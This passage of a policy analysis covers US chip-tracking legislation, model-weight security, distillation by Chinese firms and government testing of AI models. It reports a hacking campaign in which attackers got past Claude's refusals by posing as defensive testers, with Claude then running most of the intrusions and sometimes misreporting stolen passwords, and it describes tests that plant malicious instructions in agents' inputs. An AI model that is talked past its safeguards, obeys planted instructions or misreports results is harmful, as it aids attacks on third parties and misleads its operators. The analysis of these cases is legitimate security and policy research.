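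The deadlines matter more to people who expect very powerful AI soon. If the president signs the defence bill at the end of December 2026 with the June wording, the first checks might not become compulsory until December 2027. A requirement for better methods might not come until December 2030, because officials would have two years to study them and another two to act. Rehman complained that some of the bill's deadlines would fall after they expected advanced AI to arrive. The Commerce Department could act before the deadlines.

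Rehman suspected that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, was behind the delays. Its public letter against the bill can't have caused the one-year deadline, which was in Huizenga's draft seven months before the letter. But the association could have lobbied privately, and Huizenga has said that the bill benefited from "industry feedback" and technical help from the administration.

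The June amendment would also let the Commerce Secretary waive the requirements altogether. The secretary would first have to find that the requirements placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that other powers over exports had not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification. These conditions would make a waiver hard to defend if officials had done nothing else about the foreign competition.

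### Backdoors and kill switches

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, described the tracking requirements in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about his account.

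Nvidia's own products provide better evidence. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in, and had been demonstrating it privately for months. This weakens the claim about feasibility, since the bill requires only techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law. The word "untested" was fairer, because software that works for a customer monitoring its own chips may not work against a smuggler trying to fool it.

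A more serious objection is that tracking could make the chips less secure. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It pointed out that medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars use them. If every chip had the same remote control, a hacker who took it over could do a great deal of damage. NVIDIA called such hardware controls a "gift to hackers and hostile actors".

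Nvidia published this statement in English and Chinese in August 2025. Chinese regulators had summoned its executives the week before over fears that the H20 could track its users, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, and the Chip Security Act had been public since May. Nvidia was therefore trying to persuade Beijing that its chips had no such features while persuading Congress not to require them. Chinese officials may have been sincerely worried or wanted a reason to steer companies towards Chinese chips. Either way, the bill helped them, because its sponsors were openly proposing to make American chips report their location.

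A location check only requires the chip to sign a number and send it back. Unlike a kill switch, it doesn't make the chip obey an order to stop working, so someone who took over the server could learn where the chips were but could not turn them off. Still, any program that runs on a company's servers and communicates with the outside gives hackers another target, and customers may not want Nvidia or the U.S. government to have an inventory of their data centres.

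Nvidia also had some reason to fear that location checks would lead to a kill switch. The May 2025 text required officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of chips that someone had acquired illegally, which could include disabling them. The later versions dropped this and added that nothing in the bill directs officials to require a kill switch, geofencing or physical changes to a chip to verify its location. This is weaker than saying that nothing in the bill allows such requirements, and it doesn't clearly forbid officials from imposing them under other powers. Still, Congress would not be asking for geofencing, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had wanted.

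Nvidia has since become much keener on tracking and has released its software, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service. A small program on the customer's servers sends information to Nvidia's cloud service, and Nvidia uses cryptography to confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips. The company estimates the chips' location partly from communication delays, EconoTimes reported. When it announced the service, Nvidia repeated that its chips contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

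In November 2026, during the scandal over Huang, Nvidia began to make the software compulsory for some customers. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reported that cloud providers in the region would have to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software was then monitoring more than 100,000 chips. That is a substantial test, but the figure is only about a sixth of the number of H200s reportedly in Hong Kong.

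Nvidia can no longer easily argue that location checks are inherently dangerous, since it requires them itself. It can still argue that a company rather than the government should run them, and that software is safer than permanent changes to the hardware. The June amendment largely reflects the second point.

Industry groups also complain that tracking would hurt American sales abroad. Supporters of the bill say it would increase them, because the government could allow more sales to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia if it were confident that the chips would stay there. The Commerce Department's rules of November 2026 make this more plausible, because they require a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which officials consider unusually risky. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in the region, told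 Martin that the new rules burdened honest customers, but that his company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approvals.

Supporters in Congress have made the same case from the beginning. In the original bill, they expressed the hope that chip security would allow "streamlined and larger shipments". Safety advocates who want to know where AI chips are should welcome the tracking, but those who want fewer companies and countries to have the chips may not like the larger shipments it makes possible.

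### Could the same checks verify an agreement?

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train AI models above a certain size. Each would suspect the other of cheating, and neither could rely on watching for new models, because a developer can train one in secret. The thousands of chips that a large training run needs would be much harder to hide. The two governments could declare their chips and data centres, check that the chips stayed there, and send inspectors if any stopped responding.

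The Chip Security Act would provide part of this system. The June amendment would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip it covers. The record would resemble the registry of advanced chips that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wants. Companies would also learn how often location checks fail, and officials would learn how smugglers get around them.

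But a chip's location doesn't show whether its owner is obeying a limit on training, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer questions for users of a permitted one. Inspectors would need workload verification, a way to confirm what kind of computation a chip has been doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in their memory, which inspectors could later compare with the training runs a developer had declared.

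The May 2025 text specifically required officials to study workload verification. The August draft dropped that requirement, and the June amendment did not restore it, although officials could still study the subject under a general clause about preventing unauthorised use. Objections from companies that don't want their work monitored seem at least as likely an explanation as hawks discarding something that only safety advocates cared about. Hawks have a use for workload verification too, because it could help them find Chinese companies that train models on rented chips abroad.

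The June amendment also leaves out chips in the United States. The same software could run as easily on Nvidia chips in Texas as on those in Malaysia. But an agreement between the United States and China would have to let each country inspect the other's data centres, so Congress would have to pass a quite different law. China would need to provide a similar system for chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

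Chinese officials would also have good reason to distrust a system built for the export controls. American officials can trust an Nvidia chip's answers because an American company designed the chip and controls its keys. Beijing would see this as a weakness, because Washington could order the company to fake the answers from American data centres. Nvidia has published the code of its monitoring program, which would help, but reading the code doesn't show whether the hardware holding the keys can be trusted. The two sides would probably have to run the servers jointly and take apart a random sample of each other's chips.

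They would also need a higher standard of proof. Tracking that stopped most smuggling would be a great success for the export controls, but under a treaty, the chips that still got through might be enough to train the forbidden model. China could also hardly declare its smuggled chips without admitting it had them, and there could be a very large number if the CNAS estimate is about right. An agreement might have to include an amnesty for them.

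On-site inspections, the least technical option in the bill, may be the most useful one for a treaty. They would be easier to adapt than delay measurements because they don't depend on who designed the chip, and each country could send its own inspectors. The inspections would have to be unannounced, as Rehman wanted for the export controls.

Using the technology against China first could make Beijing less willing to accept it later, and Beijing's reaction to the H20 is some evidence of that. But Nvidia made tracking compulsory only when it was under heavy pressure over smuggling, and hardly anyone in Congress was asking for a way to verify a treaty. Without the hawks, the technology would probably still exist only in research papers. The June amendment would also require officials to estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale, which the negotiators of any future agreement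 would want to know.

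## Chinese espionage and the protection of model weights

An exported chip has to travel by ship or plane, but a thief can send model weights over the internet. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

China hawks see stolen weights as a way around the export controls, because a thief needs only enough chips to run the model, not to train it. AI safety advocates also worry that the thief will remove the model's safeguards, and that the original developer won't be able to ban users, watch for misuse or fix faults it discovers later.

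The threat of theft also makes it harder for developers to slow down. Suppose an American developer is a year ahead of its rivals and wants to spend six months testing a model. If a spy copies the model in the first week, a rival can release it untested, and the developer loses its lead. A developer that expects this has little reason to wait. Good security would make a pause possible, but developers could still choose not to take one.

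### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-known American prosecution for AI espionage concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese-born software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. He worked on the software that manages chips in Google's data centres and had permission to read the files he took. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He began on 21 May 2022 and continued for nearly a year.

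About three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. In November he sent its members a document about Google's computing platform, which used ten thousand AI chips. The document included the line "We just need to replicate and upgrade it." He did not tell Google about either company.

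Google caught Ding only after he uploaded more files in December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. On 29 December Google learned that he had appeared at an investors' conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

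The number of stolen files grew as the case went on. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put it at more than 500, and the second indictment at more than 1,000. Prosecutors eventually told the court that the former Google engineer had transferred 1,255 documents, totaling an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

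The second indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. Three cover the TPU, Google's own AI chip, along with its machines and software. Two cover Google's systems for running GPUs, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells, and the other two cover a custom network card and its software. None of the categories includes model weights. Ding's method of pasting material into a notes application would not have worked for weights, which can take up a terabyte.

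### From espionage to theft

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of trade secret. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for theft, and requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the crime would benefit a foreign government or a body connected with one.

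In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage and said Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government". Prosecutors had shown that he applied to a Chinese government talent programme and hoped to work with two state-controlled bodies. His lawyers argued that there was no evidence that he meant to use the documents to help Zhisuan or Beijing. One of them told the jury that for months Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

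The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He mainly objected that the thefts prosecutors had put to the jury ended in April 2023, while their evidence about the Chinese state came from that autumn. He wrote that even the later evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

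On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison, minus one day. The sentence also includes two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a $25,000 fine instead. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

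The government has continued to treat the case as a matter of foreign policy. In October 2026 it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the Beijing start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three related investment entities. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant stakes in the five entities, under a law that covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets (VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)). Beijing strongly objected (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

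Ding's case shows that an employee with ordinary permissions could take a great deal from one of the world's most experienced technology companies without anyone noticing for a year and a half. That is a good argument for watching insiders more closely, but a weaker one for measures designed specifically for weights, because he took none. The case also matters more to hawks than to safety advocates, because hawks want to protect any technology that gives America a lead, including chip designs, and Ding's files did not contain a dangerous model. Even the chip designs would have been hard to use without advanced factories, which the export controls of October 2022 were meant to keep China from building.

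### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published the standard work on the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights*, for RAND in 2024. The group included Jeff Alstott, who had come to RAND from the Biden White House, and Dan Lahav, who runs the security company Irregular. The team identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting a software flaw to bribing an employee or tampering with hardware before it arrives. They estimated how feasible each would be for five kinds of attacker, and defined a security level (SL) to match each kind.

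| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper limit of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
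| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

Ding belongs in the third row because he was an insider working alone. A Chinese intelligence agency that badly wanted a particular model would be in the fifth.

Most of the recommendations are familiar from other industries. A developer should keep its weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, set up an insider-threat programme and pay outsiders to try to steal them. The report also recommends confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware. For the highest level of security, it suggests isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave the building.

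Limits on outgoing data work because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. If a data centre generates a billion tokens a day for its users, at about four bytes each, it sends out four gigabytes of text. A limit of ten gigabytes a day would easily allow this, but a thief would need at least 100 days to extract a one-terabyte model, even using the entire limit. The same limit would hardly have slowed Ding, whose 14,000 pages would total 1.4 gigabytes at a tenth of a megabyte each.

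RAND has since tried to extend the scheme to what it calls algorithmic insights, the research ideas that make training more efficient. A researcher can reveal one in a short conversation, and there is no single file to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal them and proposes another five security levels.

### What developers and government have adopted

Developers have improved their security somewhat, as measured by RAND's scale. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections with its model Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that more than one person must approve certain access to the weights. It designed them mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not promise that they would stop a determined government. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend security for models that reach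 certain dangerous abilities.

Practice may lag behind these documents. In *Security*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, a speaker said that some developers' weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops, though he expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centres. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first revision of a proposed standard, sets out detailed requirements for data centres that could withstand the most capable states. Its publication two years after RAND's report suggests that much of the top level had remained undefined.

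The federal government has mostly relied on persuasion. The Trump administration scrapped the Biden administration's plan to put weights under export controls. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the National Security Agency write a security guide for developers, which would be useful, but companies could ignore it. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health industries enforce security standards and found that a working system needs a capable agency in charge, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance.

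SL5 security is one of the few measures that both camps support and that would mainly restrict American AI companies. Chip controls burden Nvidia and Chinese customers, whereas SL5 would make work slower and more expensive for the American developers that hawks want to stay ahead. That may be why security measures have advanced less in Congress than chip controls.

### The hacking campaign of 2025

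More recently, advocates have drawn on two incidents in which people misused American models without stealing their weights. One became public in November 2025, when Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to run a hacking campaign.

The hackers got past Claude's refusals by convincing it that it was working on defensive tests for a cybersecurity company. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation by itself, against about 30 targets that included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Paul Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so the human operators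 had to check its results.

Securing the weights would not have prevented the incident, because the hackers used Claude through accounts, as customers do. Chip controls would not have helped either, since Claude was running on Anthropic's American computers. The incident is better evidence for checking who customers are, watching for suspicious use, and testing models for hacking ability before release.

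The campaign indirectly supports the case for securing model weights. Anthropic could detect it and ban the accounts because the model was on Anthropic's own servers. If the group had held a copy of the weights, it could have removed the refusals instead of tricking the model, and Anthropic might never have found out.

### Distillation

The second incident was a series of accusations about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models by "new, obfuscated methods", as Defense One (2026) reported.

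The White House took up the complaint on 23 April 2026 in NSTM-4, a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) quotes him accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, they used coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks.

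The memo told agencies to share intelligence with American developers, help them strengthen their defences and look for ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. It was not a binding regulation and announced no sanctions, as The Next Web pointed out. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). Bill Huizenga, who also leads the Chip Security Act in the House, sponsored the bill, and John Moolenaar co-sponsored it.

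Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Safety advocates make the same argument. But he said the copies did not match the full abilities of the originals, so distillation is less dangerous than the theft of weights. The article blurs this difference by calling distillation espionage in its headline and describing foreigners breaking into American networks. A company that distils a model through fake accounts gets its answers from the developer's own service. This breaks the terms of that service, but it is much less clear than in Ding's case that anything was stolen in law.

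A Chinese commentary from Fudan University describes the American complaints as a technical dispute that became a new round of technology controls. It attributes the complaints to unease about China's progress, especially with open models, whose weights anyone can download. American developers' commercial reason to complain about cheap competitors doesn't make Anthropic's figures wrong.

After the memo, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for a halt to chip exports. The link between the copying and chip exports is fairly weak, because the copying itself takes very little computing power. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would provide 16 billion tokens of training text. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, and DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion weights at a time, so a similar model would need about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations to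 learn from the whole collection. A thousand H20s at 40 percent of top speed could do this in about eight hours.

However, the developer must already have a capable model to train, and building one takes far more training. DeepSeek trained the model underneath R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, over 900 times as many. A developer also needs chips to serve its customers. A halt to exports would therefore make distillation less profitable by slowing everything else a Chinese developer does. But it could also give companies short of chips more reason to copy from those that have plenty. The group already wanted tighter chip controls, and the memo gave it a new opportunity to ask for them.

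Distillation is better evidence for account controls than for weight security. Developers can verify customers' identities, look for thousands of accounts asking similar questions, and share what they find with one another. Weight security would not help, because distillation uses a model's answers, and customers need to be able to query the model.

### The costs of tighter security

Many of the researchers at American AI companies were born in China, and cases like Ding's make it easy to suspect all of them. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese espionage, which it ended after complaints that it encouraged bias against people of Chinese descent. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, though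 he indicated that he was unlikely to dismiss the espionage charges at that stage. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*).

Suspicion could also make security worse. A researcher who abandons an American career for China takes along years of the know-how that RAND found hard to protect. The visa restrictions that Humans First has proposed carry the same risk. Birthplace would have been a poor guide to Ding, since many colleagues who shared his stole nothing. The useful warning signs were his uploads, his second job and someone else scanning his badge, and a company can check all employees for those.

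Tighter security also makes it harder for outsiders to check what developers are doing. Some safety research requires access to the weights, because researchers want to study the calculations inside a model as well as its answers. Sharing weights risks a leak. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Developers could let outside researchers work under supervision on the developers' machines, but the developers would then decide who got in. Monitoring that catches spies can also catch an employee who wants to warn the public about a dangerous model. Dividing staff into groups that can't discuss their work leaves fewer people who know enough to give such a warning.

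Finally, most of these measures would do little to prevent accidents. A developer can guard its weights perfectly and still train a model that pursues the wrong goal. The one important exception is a limit on outgoing data, which would slow a model trying to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, just as it would slow a human thief. But a model doesn't have to escape to do harm, because developers give their models access to email, software and other companies' systems.

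## Government testing of AI models under a security mandate

Testing a model before its release can reveal some dangers that guarding its weights does not address, such as a tendency to deceive users. A small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is responsible for this work in the US government. It started as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration gave it a security mandate and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its record is the most direct evidence of whether presenting safety work as national security preserves that work or changes it.

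### From safety institute to CAISI

NIST launched the institute under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to MeriTalk. The institute's strategy, published in May 2024, was based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science (NIST). In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart began jointly testing models before release, and the US government hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in San Francisco.

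Trump then cancelled Biden's order, the institute's founding document. The institute had no part in the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and its supporters had reason to fear it would be closed, though it is unclear whether officials ever planned this. That was the situation in March 2025, when technology and safety groups told Howard Lutnick in a letter that they accepted a "security-focused approach" at NIST.

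Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May that the institute would keep "safety" in its name and largely the same responsibilities. Five days later, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced a name without that word and complained that people had long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". His remark was awkward for anyone who hoped that national security would be a safe way to describe the institute's work. Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that February.

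Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change. Its spokesman, MacKenzie, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

### The old and new mandates

The left column below draws on two summaries of the 2024 strategy, ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) and Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Releases AI Safety Strategy, Announces Plan for Global Cooperation* (2024). The right column comes from Lutnick's announcement.

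| | AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | National security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Model testing | Tests of advanced models for potential and emerging risks | Unclassified evaluations, and voluntary agreements with developers |
| Foreign models | Not among the main functions | Evaluations of adversaries' models, including for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |
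| Guidance | Guidelines for evaluation | Guidelines on security, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Research | Technical research on safety | Research with industry on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI |
| Other countries | A global scientific network on AI safety | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and US dominance of AI standards |

Safety advocates care most about the change from "potential and emerging" risks to "demonstrable" ones. Testers can already show that a model helps people break into computers, but they can't easily show that a future model would resist correction. Safety advocates want the government to study that danger before it can be demonstrated. The new wording doesn't forbid such work, because the listed risks are only examples, but an official who wanted to cut the work could plausibly cite the wording as a reason.

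Individual rights also disappeared from the mandate, a bigger loss to people who work on bias and discrimination than to those who fear catastrophe. The tasks in the last row changed most. The institute was originally supposed to help other countries make AI safe, but it now had orders to protect American companies from those countries' rules.

### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first big evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standardised tests. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model cost 35 percent less for similar performance.

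DeepSeek's models did much worse on security than the American ones. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using other software, by planting malicious instructions in the material they were working on. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions, and in the simulation they sent phishing emails and stole passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

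CAISI has continued to test leading Chinese models:

| Model | Report published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
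| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | September 2026 | The strongest open-weight model for cyber operations |

All four models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. Anthropic published the GLM-5.3 finding in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

CAISI compares models' overall ability with a method borrowed from school exams. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI converts the results to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5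 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

The eight-month estimate depends heavily on which tests it includes. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 performed about as well as American models that were two months old. In CAISI's tests, V4 was close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and most science, but it solved only 32 percent of the hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. On a private test of translating code between programming languages, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

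Hawks can use these figures to judge how the race is going, and safety advocates can use them to estimate how long a dangerous ability takes to become available to everyone. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. NIST's summary also notes that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those resist jailbreaks.

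### Advocacy or measurement?

There are good reasons to suspect that these reports are advocacy for American companies. Lutnick introduced the first by saying it was clear "that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The propaganda test looked only for Chinese government narratives, so it couldn't show whether American models have their own slant. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes a wider official campaign in which the State Department told embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models. He suspects the motive may be partly protectionist.

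Lutnick's summary was also an exaggeration. Scores that CAISI published later, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, show DeepSeek V3.1 less than a point behind GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge and slightly ahead of Opus 4 on a difficult science test. But DeepSeek was far behind GPT-5 at hacking, scoring 40 percent to GPT-5's 73.5 percent.

But CAISI's testers have reported results that don't suit Lutnick. They found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the previous year's finding on cost. They also found that GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak and hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. For the V4 report, they chose the benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that they were running the model properly.

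CAISI therefore seems to have measured honestly, even if the choice of what to measure was political. Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Its reports describe the weaknesses of DeepSeek's safeguards in detail but reveal little about whether the government thinks any particular American model is safe to release.

### Tests of American models

Many of CAISI's published figures on American models come from the same reports, which use those models for comparison. The figures show, for example, that GPT-5.5 is much better at hacking than Opus 4.6, which solved 46 percent of the challenges, and that American models refused more of the sensitive biological questions than GLM-5.2 did.

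CAISI has also worked with the company Scale AI to develop DualChem, a test of chemical risk described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its 600 chemistry questions cover knowledge that could be used to make either useful or harmful materials. The test is meant to measure uplift, the help that a model gives a novice beyond what the person already knows. The roughly 30 leading models that Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

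The government chose chemistry as the subject. Its partnership with Scale began in February 2025, before the centre was renamed, so some of the centre's work on weapons started under the old mandate and continued under the new one.

### Money, staff and independence

The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Senator Jim Banks says Nvidia spent half that amount fighting his bill. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026), and the head of NIST has been filling in.

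In autumn 2026 the administration renamed the centre again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The mandate on NIST's CAISSI page is nearly word for word the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which Congress began asking about in August. This can't be entirely right, because the GLM-5.3 assessment came out in September, and by early December the centre was seeking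 comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift. But its most recent published assessments of individual models were of Chinese ones.

Congress could make the centre harder to abolish by writing it into law. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this and authorise the centre's funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). OpenAI has asked for the centre to get more money and support.

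### Export controls on American models

CAISI can't stop a company from releasing a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a different power to do so.

Anthropic had just released two models, Mythos 5 and a weaker version for the public, Fable 5. Amazon and other companies warned the government that users could jailbreak them, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The worry was that attackers would use the models to find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports that an official told Axios the administration had earlier asked Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined.

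On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Just Security notes that Commerce has often used such letters to control semiconductor exports to China. This one required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, and switched the models off for everyone.

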